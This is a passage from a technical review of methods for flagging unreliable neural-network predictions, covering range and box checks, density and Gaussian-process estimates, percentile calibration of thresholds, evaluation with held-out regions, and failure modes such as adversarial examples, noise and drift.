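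They also made the network inaccurate on purpose so that LADDR would have many errors to detect. With a better model, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. If only 2% of predictions were bad and LADDR performed as it did on the familiar simulations, it would flag about 79 of every 1,000 predictions, and about 62 of those 79 predictions would be good.

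## Replacing triangles with boxes, densities or Gaussian processes

A nearest-neighbour check has to search the training inputs for every query. A range check stores only the smallest and largest training value of each input variable and flags any query with a value outside those limits. The limits form a box around the training inputs. With 1,000 variables, the program stores 2,000 numbers and makes at most 2,000 comparisons per query, however large the training set is.

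The box always contains the convex hull, so a query outside the box is also outside the hull. But a query inside the box can still be outside the hull. In the four-point example, with A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (0, 1) and D = (1.2, 1.2), the box is a square with sides of 1.2, and the hull covers 83% of it. The query (1.15, 0.05) is in a corner of the box that the hull doesn't cover.

Kramer, Leonard and Ungar point out in *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*, a patent first filed in 1991, that these corners are much bigger when the variables are correlated. Suppose two variables both run from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1. The training inputs then lie in a diagonal strip that covers 19% of the square. With five such pairs of variables, they lie in only 0.025% of the ten-dimensional box. A query with values of 0.1 and 0.9 for one pair passes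 the check, although no training input is close to it. An engineer who knows the relationship can catch this query by adding a range check on the difference between the two variables.

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlations by measuring how far a query is from the average training input, relative to how much the training inputs vary in that direction. Kramer and colleagues warn that it suits only data that form a single, roughly Gaussian cloud. In the earlier example with two clusters, the average falls in the middle of the gap, so a query there would look more typical than any training input.

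### Boxes inside a classifier

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, apply range checks to a classifier's hidden layers instead of its inputs:

1. Choose a hidden layer to monitor.
2. Run the training inputs through the network and record the layer's values, separately for each class.
3. Split each class's values into clusters and put the smallest possible box around each cluster.
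4. For a query, find the predicted class and check whether the layer's values fall inside any of that class's boxes. If they don't, flag the prediction.

A single box around two separate clusters would also cover the gap between them, so each cluster gets its own. But smaller clusters lead to more false alarms. Suppose the layer has 100 units whose values are independent. If a box encloses 1,000 training inputs, about 18% of ordinary queries from the same cluster fall outside it. If it encloses only 200, about 63% do. Correlations between units lower these figures. Widening the boxes does too, but it also lets through more unfamiliar inputs.

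Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on standard image collections. They left some classes out of training and treated images from those classes as unfamiliar. They present the method as a way to choose a balance between false warnings and missed unfamiliar images. Like other feature-based checks, the monitor would miss the dogs in the earlier test if their hidden values matched those of the cats.

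### Tiling everything a known process can produce

Boxes around recorded values show where the training inputs lie, but not how wrong the network might be there. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) use boxes to prove limits on the network's error. Their method, Tiler, needs a complete description of the possible states of the world and an exact rule for the inputs that each state can produce. It doesn't use the training inputs.

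Their case study has a camera above a straight road. The state is the camera's sideways offset from the centreline and its viewing angle. The rule is the geometry that turns a camera position into an image of 32 by 32 pixels. A network has to work out the offset and angle from the image, and Tiler limits its error as follows:

1. Divide the states into small tiles, for example offsets from 10.0 to 10.1 and angles from 20.0 to 20.1 degrees.
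2. Find the range of correct answers in each tile. Here the true offset is between 10.0 and 10.1.
3. Calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel can take within the tile. These ranges form a box that contains every image the tile can produce.
4. Use an optimisation program to find the network's lowest and highest outputs over the whole box.
5. Compare the two ranges. If the network's output for the offset is between 9.8 and 10.6, the error is at most 0.6, the larger of 10.6 − 10.0 and 10.1 − 9.8.

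Yang and Rinard covered offsets from −40 to 40 units, where a unit is about 5 centimetres, and angles from −60 to 60 degrees. They divided this range into 960,000 tiles, each 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees, and solved four optimisation problems per tile. This took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

This proved that, for every image in this idealised world, the network's error is at most 12.66 units in offset (about 63 centimetres) and 7.13 degrees in angle. The largest errors found by sampling were 9.12 units and 4.08 degrees, so the limits are fairly tight. The limits are also much lower in most places, with the offset limit below 2.65 units for 99% of the states.

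Smaller tiles give tighter error limits. Even a perfect network gets a limit equal to the width of the tile, because the method compares the whole range of correct answers in the tile with the whole range of outputs. The total running time was lowest with a tile size of 0.2, because smaller tiles were more numerous and larger ones made each optimisation problem harder.

The program can use the same boxes to check a query by finding every box that contains the image and applying the largest of their error limits to the prediction. If no box contains the image, no state in the model could have produced it, so the program should flag it. Storing the boxes for the case study would take about a gigabyte at one byte per number, because only the lower half of the image changes.

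An image can pass the check without being genuine, because the boxes also contain images that no camera position would produce. Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to recognise those. For an image that passes, they can guarantee only that the same box contains a genuine image for which the network is accurate to within the limit, and that the network's outputs for the two images lie within the same range.

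Tiler depends on an accurate description of the world. The case study fixes the width of the road, the height of the camera and the brightness of every surface, so a real photograph, with shadows and other cars, would probably fall outside every box. Adding those things to the description quickly makes the running time too long. One more variable, divided into 100 steps, would raise it from 15 hours to about 62 days if each tile took as long as before. Yang and Rinard expect the method to work for other problems with few state variables and a precise model of how inputs are produced.

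### Inferring conditions from the network's weights

*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) derives its limits from the trained network's weights. Its method, DeepInfer, starts with a condition on the output, such as a score of at least 0.95, and works backwards through the layers to find a condition on each input variable.

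The idea comes from program verification, where such a condition guarantees the desired result. DeepInfer's conditions don't guarantee it. Most layers have different numbers of inputs and outputs, so the method can't invert them exactly and uses a least-squares approximation. The published rule also seems to handle the layer's constant term wrongly. For example, if a layer computes 2x + 1, x must be at least 2 for the output to be at least 5. The rule as printed divides 5 by 2 and then subtracts 1, which gives 1.5, but at 1.5 the output is only 4.

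DeepInfer therefore treats the conditions as evidence. It counts how many validation inputs break each variable's condition and averages these counts to get a threshold. For new data, it compares each variable's count with the threshold, then uses a small decision tree to label each prediction correct, incorrect or uncertain.

Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 networks trained on four tables of data, with 8 to 28 input variables. For the more accurate networks, they reported an average recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.84. Recall here means the share of correct predictions that the method accepted, so a method that accepted everything would have a recall of 1.

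On 24 of the 29 networks, the method also accepted at least 83% of the wrong predictions. For one network that predicts diabetes, it accepted 33 of the 34 wrong predictions and flagged one of the 119 correct ones. Accepting every prediction would have given almost the same F1 score. These counts add up to two flagged predictions, but another table in the paper lists 45 for the same network. DeepInfer checks each network's whole test set in less than four seconds, but these results give little reason to rely on it.

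### Local density and local accuracy

A box check gives the same result for every point inside the box, however many training inputs are nearby. The network that Kramer and colleagues patented outputs how densely the training inputs surround a query and how accurate its predictions are in that area.

It is a radial-basis network. Each hidden unit has a centre, which the training program places in the middle of a cluster of training inputs, and a width. The unit's activation is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance. To get the density for a unit, the program adds up the activations that all the training inputs cause in it, then divides by the number of training inputs and by the unit's volume. The density at a query is a weighted average over the units:

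density = (sum of activation × unit density) / (sum of activations + 1 − largest activation)

Suppose two units have densities of 0.8 and 0.2. A query that activates them at 0.9 and 0.1 has a density of 0.74/1.1, or about 0.67. A distant query that activates both at 0.01 has a density of about 0.01. Without the "1 − largest activation" term, the distant query's density would be 0.5, because the weights would depend only on the query's relative closeness to the two units.

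To measure accuracy, the program trains the network repeatedly, leaving out some of the training inputs each time, and records the errors on those it left out. It uses the errors near each unit to calculate a 95% confidence interval for that unit. A query's interval is the average of the units' intervals, weighted by activation.

Far from the data, this interval settles at the value for the nearest unit instead of continuing to widen. A user who looked only at the interval would see an ordinary margin of error, but the density would show that the query is very unfamiliar.

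Kramer and colleagues first tried the network on a function of one variable, with training inputs between −1 and 1. Using the lowest density at any training input as the threshold, the network flagged queries below −1.1 or above 0.99. A simpler score, the largest activation of any unit, was less precise. With a threshold of 0.5, it flagged only queries below −1.27 or above 1.09. When they made the noise in the outputs increase with x, the confidence interval widened too, but the density scores stayed much the same because they depend only on the inputs.

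A density threshold from one problem may not suit another. On a scale where the greatest density is 1, the lowest density at a training input was 0.554 in the one-variable problem. In a simulation of a chemical reactor, with 13 inputs and 114 training examples, it was 0.33, so a threshold of 0.554 would have flagged some of the reactor's training examples.

### Kernel density estimates

The patented network estimates density from a few clusters. Kernel density estimation is more detailed, since it puts a bump, called a kernel, on every training input and averages their heights at the query. The user has to choose the width of the bumps, because bumps that are too wide fill the gaps in the data, and bumps that are too narrow cause ordinary queries between training inputs to be flagged. Kramer and colleagues saw a similar effect from the number of units in their network. A version with 30 units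 followed the shape of the training data better than one with fewer units.

Density can detect gaps that the convex hull covers, but it becomes hard to estimate as the number of variables grows. Suppose a million training inputs are spread evenly over a box, and the bumps used to estimate density cover about a fifth of each variable's range. A typical query has about 40,000 training inputs within that range when there are two variables, but only about 0.1 when there are ten, so most queries have none. A density score also penalizes rare conditions. If a query in a sparse area is right next to an accurate training input, the nearest-neighbour distance is small but the density is still low.

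With deep networks, researchers usually estimate the density of features from the hidden layers. SelfChecker, a tool by Xiao and colleagues, does this to detect wrong classifications. Ahmed and colleagues compared it with DeepInfer on the same 29 networks and report that SelfChecker had an average recall of 0.59 and an F1 score of 0.52. SelfChecker stopped with an error on five networks and rejected every prediction on 15 others.

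The error was a singular matrix, which usually means some of a layer's features never change or are exact combinations of others. Anyone using a density score on hidden layers should first remove such features or add a tiny amount to each feature's variance. The poor results on the other networks may have less to do with density. SelfChecker's original evaluation used image classifiers with more than eight layers and several outputs, whereas these networks had three to seven layers and many had only one output.

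### Gaussian-process variance

A Gaussian process supplies a prediction and a variance for every query. It treats the true function as a random draw from a family of smooth functions, in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. In the version that Chang and colleagues tested, the similarity of two points is e^(−distance²/τ), where τ sets how far each training input's influence reaches. The variance at a query is:

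variance = τ_f × (1 − φᵀA⁻¹φ)

- φ is the list of similarities between the query and each training input.
- A is the matrix of similarities between the training inputs themselves.
- τ_f is the overall variance of the outputs.

The variance is zero at a training input and approaches τ_f far from all training inputs. The usual 95% band extends two standard deviations on either side of the prediction.

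The recorded outputs affect the variance only through τ_f and τ. With two training inputs, at 0 and 1, and a query at 0.5, two standard deviations come to 0.67 times the overall standard deviation of the outputs if τ is 1, and 0.07 times if τ is 10. For the same data and query, the stronger assumption about smoothness makes the band almost ten times narrower.

The band contains the true output about 95% of the time only if the possible outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, their correlation depends on distance in the assumed way, and one value of τ suits the whole input space. A function that is flat in one region and rippled in another violates the last assumption. The fitting program normally picks the value of τ that makes the recorded outputs most likely, but this doesn't help if no single value suits every region.

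In the artificial tests described earlier, Chang and colleagues found that the band was close to the true error for the smooth bowl. For the rippled function, it was too narrow by up to five orders of magnitude, so an error of 0.1 could come with a band of about 0.000001. With 8,192 training inputs, the band remained too narrow for queries inside the hull until there were about 18 variables. It probably widened then because the training inputs were so far apart.

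The Delaunay estimate was too large in these tests, which leads to unnecessary checks. An estimate that is too small is usually worse for a checker, because it lets bad predictions through with a strong assurance that they are accurate.

The band was also far too narrow on the airfoil images, even inside the hull. Chang and colleagues suggest that the lift-to-drag ratio wasn't a smooth function of the encoded images. A Matérn kernel, a similarity formula that allows rougher functions, might have done better.

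The tests by Chang and colleagues may understate what a carefully tuned Gaussian process can do. They used one similarity formula throughout and avoided tuning it for particular problems, because every such choice would need checking. They also left out the "nugget", a small number added to the diagonal of A to allow for noise in the outputs and keep the calculation stable when training inputs are very close together. A specialist would normally consider tuning the formula and adding a nugget. But the user of a checker often doesn't know how rough the true function is, and in that case Chang and colleagues question whether the band is useful.

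How the band changes as data are added can still be informative. On the smooth function, the band and the error both shrank by orders of magnitude with more training inputs. When some variables had far smaller ranges than others, both stayed almost flat, even after rescaling. A band that stays flat as data are added may be a sign of badly skewed inputs.

Fitting a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training inputs, and memory proportional to the square. For 10,000 training inputs, the matrix takes up 0.8 gigabytes. For 100,000, it takes up 80 gigabytes, and the fit takes 1,000 times as long.

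### Choosing a method

Chang and colleagues conclude that the smoothness of the true function matters more than anything else about the data. Gaussian processes do extremely well on smooth problems, while Delaunay interpolation is more robust on rough ones and gives more useful error estimates. A user who doesn't know whether a problem is smooth or rough can fit both and compare them on held-out data.

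The methods also work in combination. A range check takes almost no computation, so it makes sense to run it first and use the slower methods only on queries that pass. The limits in the table are rough because most of the evidence comes from small problems.

| Method | Number of input variables | Data needed | Effect of noisy outputs | Time per query | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaunay triangulation | Up to about ten | Enough to put most ordinary queries inside the hull | Adds directly to the error bound | Hundredths of a second or more | Yes, if the curvature limit is known |
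| Nearest-neighbour distance or trust score | Dozens, if distances are meaningful | Works with little or a lot | Using several neighbours reduces it | Very short | No |
| Nearest-neighbour error bound | Two or three | Very dense | Adds directly to the error bound | Very short | Yes, if the slope limit is known |
| Range check | Any number | Enough to show the normal ranges | None | Almost none | No |
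| Boxes in a hidden layer | Any number | Many examples of each class | Wrong labels can stretch the boxes | Almost none | No |
| Tiling | Few state variables, but the input can be an image | No training data, but an exact model of how inputs arise | The model must include any noise in the inputs | A search through the boxes, after hours of preparation | Yes, for inputs the model can produce |
| Conditions inferred from weights | 8 to 28 in tests | A validation set | Little evidence | Very short | No |
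| Kernel density | Fewer than about ten | A lot | None on the density | Grows with the amount of data | No |
| Gaussian-process variance | Up to about 20, if the function is smooth | Up to about 10,000 training inputs | A nugget allows for it | Short, after a slow fit | Only a probability, if the assumptions hold |

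## Setting the threshold and testing the flags

A map usually gives each query a score, such as the size of its simplex, its distance outside the hull, an error estimate or the distance to its nearest training inputs. The user flags a prediction when its score exceeds a threshold. If the score is a trustworthy error bound, the threshold can be the largest error the user will tolerate. For other scores, the user can choose the threshold using held-out data.

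### A threshold from 99 held-out inputs

Suppose the user is willing to have 5% of ordinary queries flagged. The user sets aside 99 calibration inputs, which play no part in training the model or building the map, and scores them. The user then flags any query that scores above the 95th smallest calibration score.

If the query comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when we sort it with the 99 calibration scores. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5%. Ties can only lower this probability. This holds for any score and any number of input variables. With n calibration inputs and a threshold at the k-th smallest score, the probability of exceeding the threshold is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), so we need at least 19 calibration inputs for a 5% target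 and 99 for a 1% target.

The map must exclude the calibration inputs. A training input is at zero distance from itself, so a threshold set from the training inputs' scores would be far too strict.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. For nine in ten sets of 99 inputs, the true share of ordinary queries flagged is between about 2% and 9%. With 999 inputs, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. The 5% is also an average over the input space. If a tenth of queries come from a sparse area, and the rule flags 41% of those and 1% of the rest, the overall share is still 5%.

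A query outside the hull has no simplex, so its simplex size is undefined. The user can rank all outside queries above all inside ones, with those farther from the hull ranked higher. If all outside queries got the same top score instead, and five or more of the 99 calibration inputs were outside, the threshold would equal that score and the rule would never flag anything.

Under the 5% target, every flag on an ordinary query counts as a false alarm, even when the model is wrong there. To limit flags on correct predictions instead, a user can calibrate using only held-out inputs that the model predicted correctly. A user who combines two scores, such as simplex size and disagreement with the interpolant, can give each a 2.5% target to keep the total false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

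### When queries stop resembling the calibration inputs

The calculation assumes that future queries resemble the calibration inputs. If they don't, the rule may flag 60% of them or almost none. An optimiser that searches for the best design is especially likely to break this assumption because it looks for unusual inputs. An attacker is also especially likely to break it if they can see the score and adjust inputs to keep the score low.

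A large rise in the share of flagged queries can reveal the change, as it could have with the airfoil images. But the 5% figure doesn't measure errors, even when the assumption holds. A random score would still flag 5% of ordinary queries, and it would be useless. Checking whether the flags fall on bad predictions requires a test with known outputs.

### Two systems that set thresholds by percentile

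*COMPASS* (Lahiry, Banday and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends settings for supercomputer jobs, such as the number of processors. The system measures the average distance from a suggested setting to the 20 nearest training inputs, then finds the share of validation inputs with an equal or smaller distance. If that share is above 99%, it labels the suggestion "unsupported". Otherwise, it also measures how much the predictions of five models trained on slightly altered data disagree, and finds the share of validation inputs with equal or smaller disagreement. If either share is above 95%, the label is "caution". If neither is, the label is "trusted".

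With these cut-offs, about 1% of ordinary inputs should be labelled "unsupported", and between 5% and 10% should get one warning or the other, depending on how often the two scores are high together. These percentages may not apply to the suggestions, because they come from a search for good settings.

One of the paper's examples also shows how easily users could misread a percentile. The system labels a setting with a distance rank of 0.91 "trusted", with the explanation that it is closer to the training data than many validation cases, although it is at least as far away as 91% of them. The system also counts more than 380 supporting training inputs for this setting. By default, a supporting input must be closer than the 5th percentile of the validation distances, so a setting with that many would have a very low distance rank. The example must therefore use non-default parameters or contain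 a mistake.

On real hardware, run times for trusted settings were within about 7% of the predictions. This is encouraging, but we would also need the errors for settings with warnings to judge the labels.

Fan, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design*, set thresholds without a separate calibration set. Their network predicts a car's drag from its shape, using an encoder that turns each shape into a code. They score a new shape on its code's distance to the nearest training code, its average distance to the nearest five, and its highest cosine similarity to any training code, which measures how closely two codes point in the same direction. To set each threshold, they leave out each known shape in turn, score it against the rest, and take a percentile of the scores. A new shape counts as unfamiliar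 if it fails at least two of the three tests.

Taking a majority vote of the three tests changes the share of ordinary inputs flagged. If each test flags 5% of them, the vote flags about 0.7% when the tests are independent, 5% when all three always flag the same inputs, and up to 7.5% when every flagged input is flagged by exactly two tests. The two distances here are probably almost interchangeable, so they will usually agree and decide the vote. A user who wants a particular rate should calibrate the vote as a whole. The second-highest of a shape's three percentile ranks can serve as a single score for this, because the vote flags the shape when that rank is too high.

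The 450 known shapes consist of 150 variants of each of three vehicles. When one is left out, 149 variants of the same vehicle remain, so the thresholds describe how far a new variant of a known car normally lies from the others. A sedan of a different design failed all three tests, as it should, but this is evidence from only one new car. Its nearest training code was 49.2 away, compared with 35.1 for a familiar sedan.

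Fan and colleagues use a second check while searching for a shape with less drag. They measure the Mahalanobis distance from the average training code to the best shape's code. If that code is farther from the average than 60% of the training codes, they run a full simulation. They accept the shape if the simulated drag is within 2.5% of the prediction and lower than the original car's. Otherwise they simulate more shapes nearby, retrain the network and search again.

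A cut-off of 60% would flag about 40% of ordinary shapes. That is far too many for routine predictions but reasonable here, because each search produces only one best shape to check. The Mahalanobis distance is a bigger concern, because it suits a single cluster and these codes form three. Fan and colleagues report that very few test predictions combined a large error with a low distance score. However, they tested only 45 shapes, all variants of the three known vehicles, and the average error was only 1.16%.

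### Counting what the flags achieve

Suppose a model makes 1,000 test predictions and 80 are wrong, meaning their error exceeds the user's tolerance. The map flags 100 predictions, and 40 of those are wrong. The table compares this result with flagging 100 at random and with a perfect rule.

| Rule | Errors caught | Correct predictions flagged | Errors among accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
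| Map | 40 of 80 (50%) | 60 of 920 (6.5%) | 40 of 900 (4.4%) |
| Random, on average | 8 of 80 (10%) | 92 of 920 (10%) | 72 of 900 (8%) |
| Perfect | 80 of 80 (100%) | 20 of 920 (2.2%) | 0 of 900 (0%) |

Flagging with the map reduces the error rate among accepted predictions from 8% to 4.4%, while random flagging would leave it at 8%. However, 60% of the flags are false alarms, and half of the errors go unflagged. Reporting only one of these figures could mislead the user. For example, a rule that flagged every prediction would catch all the errors, but most of its flags would be false alarms.

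Small tests make these figures very uncertain. With 40 errors among 900 accepted predictions, the true rate is probably between about 3% and 6%. With 4 errors among 90, it could be from about 2% to 11%, so the accepted error rate alone would not show that the map did better than chance.

The best threshold depends on how much effort it takes to check a prediction and how much harm a missed error does. In the example, the user makes 2.5 checks for each error found. Suppose a lower threshold would add 100 flags containing only 10 errors. Finding each of those errors would take 10 checks, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if missing an error is worse than making 10 checks. A user who chooses the threshold by looking at errors should measure the final rates on fresh data, because the threshold tends to perform better on the data used to choose it than on new data.

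When the size of an error matters more than whether it crosses a limit, the user can compare average errors with and without the flagged predictions. De Campos, Krebs and Gottschalk (2026) did this in *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching* for networks that produce a design to meet a requested performance. They scored 1,000 designs per problem and rejected the 20% with the highest scores. The score measures how far certain extra network outputs are from zero, the value they should have.

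For a gas-turbine combustor, rejecting these designs reduced the average error by 27%. Rejecting the 20% with the largest actual errors would have reduced it by 49%. Across all six problems, rejecting designs by the score reduced the average error by 8% to 27%, compared with 34% to 57% for perfect rejection. Disagreement between five separately trained networks, a common measure of uncertainty, was much less consistent. It gave the largest reduction of any score on airfoils, 18%, but on one artificial problem it raised the average error by 1%, slightly worse than rejecting designs at random.

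### Holding out whole areas

A random split draws test inputs from the same areas as the training inputs. In the car study, every test shape had 120 variants of the same vehicle in the training set. The average error of 1.16% therefore applies to new variants of known cars, and is weak evidence of the error on a new car.

This kind of test can make a flagging method look better than it is, because the share of flagged inputs will be close to its target and the accepted predictions will mostly be accurate. It can also hide the method's value, since a map has little to detect when no test input is far from the data. To find out how the method handles unfamiliar inputs, the user has to remove whole areas of the input space:

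1. Choose an area to remove. It could be everything from one source, such as one vehicle or one set of experiments, or the highest tenth of one variable. To make a gap inside the data, pick an input at random and remove the nearest 10% of the others with it.
2. Retrain the model and rebuild the map without that area. If the map uses an encoder, retrain that too.
3. Set the threshold using ordinary held-out inputs from the remaining areas, and don't change it afterwards.
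4. Measure the flags and the errors separately for the removed area and for ordinary test inputs.
5. Repeat with other areas. The number of areas matters more than the number of inputs in each, because errors within an area tend to be alike.

This test needs the model's errors on the removed inputs as well as the flags. If the user removes the inputs in the highest tenth of one variable, they all lie outside the new hull, so a hull check flags every one. If the model predicts them well, those flags are false alarms.

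The map also needs to catch more errors than simpler rules that flag the same number of predictions, such as random flagging, a range check, the distance to the nearest training input, the model's own confidence, or the disagreement between several models. If the triangulation catches 40 of the 80 errors in the example and the distance rule catches 38, the triangulation is probably not worth the extra computation.

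### Detection at different distances

The result also depends on how far the unfamiliar inputs are from the training data. De Campos and colleagues tested this by requesting performances at different distances from the nearest training performance, with each quantity scaled by its training range. The table shows the probability that their internal score is higher for an unfamiliar request than for a familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

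| Problem | 2–8% away | 5–15% away | 15–100% away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas-turbine combustor | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Airfoil | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Artificial function, 12 design variables | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Artificial function, 24 design variables | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Artificial function, 50 design variables | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Artificial function, 100 design variables | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

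Detection improved with distance on every problem. Testing only the most distant requests would have made the score look almost perfect, even though it was much less reliable near the edge of the data.

They also tried airfoil requests that were physically impossible because the drag was too low for the lift. Each requested value was within its training range, so a range check on each value would have passed all of these requests. The internal score separated them from ordinary requests with a value of 0.99, compared with 0.83 for disagreement between networks.

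The same test would be less informative for a region map. A nearest-neighbour score would detect distant inputs almost perfectly if the tester had chosen them by the same distance. Plotting the model's error against distance is more useful for a map. If the error doesn't rise with distance, the map may be detecting unfamiliar inputs correctly without helping anyone find bad predictions.

### Deciding in advance what counts as success

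*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) makes 16 recommendations for building and testing scientific models, which are meant to start a discussion about good practice. The recommendations cover models in general, but several apply directly to flagging rules.

One is for developers to specify the conditions under which they will calibrate, validate and use the model. The paper's example is a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Its developers might calibrate it with measurements of surface speed and validate it against the last decade's changes in the grounding line, where the ice begins to float. They would then use it to forecast the glacier's mass in 2100. Each step has less data to support it than the one before, and the developers have no outputs from 2100 for setting a threshold.

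Jakeman and colleagues also distinguish validation from cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly hold out part of the data and predict it from the rest. Cross-validation estimates accuracy on inputs like the training data, whereas validation uses independent data to decide whether a model is good enough for a particular purpose. The people who will rely on the model therefore have to say what "good enough" means. A sea level forecast might need to be precise to within 1% of the average value, while an aerospace design might need much greater precision.

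For a flagging rule, this means writing down, before looking at the test results, the error tolerance, the highest acceptable error rate among accepted predictions, and the number of checks the user can make. Jakeman and colleagues also recommend comparing a model with alternatives and measuring how much its errors change with different training samples and random starting points. Tests of a flagging rule should include the same repetitions, because a retrained network may make its mistakes in different places while the map stays the same.

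### Small deliberate changes

Even a well-tested map will fail to flag some wrong predictions. Distance from the training inputs is almost no help in detecting adversarial examples, which can lie very close to those inputs.

One common defence is to train the model to give the right label within a small ball around every training input. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that these balls can cover very little of the space around the surface on which realistic inputs lie. For example, if 1,024 training inputs form a grid on a flat square with sides of 1, balls of radius 0.05 around them cover the whole square. But if the square lies in a space of 100 dimensions, by their bound the balls fill at most 16% of the space within 0.05 of the square, and in 1,000 dimensions at most 1.6%. A model that is right in every ball can therefore still be wrong in most of the space near the square.

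Comparing the model's label with the nearest training input's label works better. When the training inputs are dense, their Voronoi cells stretch away from the surface, so a small step off the surface usually stays in the same cell. Let R be the shortest distance from any class's surface to a point equally close to two classes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that if every point on the surface is within 2(R − ε) of a training input, the nearest training input has the right label for every query within ε of the surface. With R = 1 and ε = 0.5, it is enough for every point on the surface to be within 1 of a training input.

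The required distance is half as long for a model that is only known to be right within R of each training input. For example, with two flat parallel surfaces of k dimensions each, such a model needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training inputs, or at least 1,024 times as many when k is 20.

The Delaunay interpolant can catch the same attacks. A training input right beside the query normally gets nearly all the weight, unless the simplex is very thin. If that input's label differs from the model's prediction, the prediction needs checking. But the guarantee for nearest neighbours assumes that the classes lie on separate surfaces, the labels are correct and the data are dense enough, which would be hard to confirm for photographs. A map built from the network's own features may also fail, because the attack can move the features into the wrong class as well as change the predicted label.

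### Jumps and noise

A jump in the true function can cause a large error even in a small simplex. Suppose a triangle has corners (0, 0), (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and the true output is 0 where x + y is below 0.06 and 1 elsewhere. The recorded outputs at the corners are 0, 1 and 1. At (0.025, 0.025), the interpolant is 0.5 but the true output is 0. A network that smooths over the jump might also return 0.5, so comparing it with the interpolant would not reveal the error. The two-sided error bound doesn't help either, because no finite curvature limit applies to a jump.

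The corner outputs do give some warning, because they differ by 1 over a distance of only 0.1. If outputs elsewhere change much more slowly, the user can flag simplices with unusually steep slopes. Comparing the network with the interpolant may even flag a correct prediction, since a network that had learned the jump correctly would return 0 and disagree with the interpolant by 0.5.

Noise causes errors at any distance from the data, so errors as large in dense areas as in sparse ones are a sign of it. Comparing the model with the interpolant doesn't show whether the next measurement will be unusually high or low. It may expose a model whose predictions vary wildly because it fit noisy outputs too closely, although the same noise affects the interpolant.

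Noise also limits how small a disagreement is worth flagging. If the noise at each corner is independent and has the same standard deviation, the interpolant's noise has that standard deviation times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the factor is 0.61. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, even a perfect model will disagree with the interpolant by more than 0.12 about 5% of the time.

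### Missing causes and change over time

Suppose a model predicts how much power a pump uses from its speed and flow rate. The fluid is thicker when cold, so temperature also affects power, but nobody recorded it. If all the training data come from summer, the model's winter predictions will be too low. The winter speeds and flow rates are similar to those in the training data, so the map doesn't flag them. The interpolant averages the same summer outputs, so its predictions will agree with the model's.

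If the training data cover both seasons, the same speed and flow rate will appear with different amounts of power. The variation looks like noise until someone sorts the errors by date and finds that they follow the seasons. Temperature can then be added as an input, although the map will need more data to cover the extra dimension. Sorting errors by machine, location or operator can reveal other missing causes.

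The pump's bearings will also wear, so after a few years it may use more power at every speed and flow rate. The map can detect a change in the inputs over time, but here only the relationship between inputs and output has changed. The model and the interpolant both reproduce the old relationship, so neither their agreement nor the distance to the training data reveals the change.

To catch errors like these, the user has to keep measuring true outputs for a random sample of accepted predictions. If the accepted error rate was 4.4% in testing, a monthly sample of 60 should contain about three errors. If the true rate rises to 15%, it should contain about nine. These checks require extra measurements, but checking only the flagged predictions would never reveal errors among the accepted ones. When the error rate rises, the user needs to replace the outdated outputs, retrain the model and set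 a new threshold from recent inputs.
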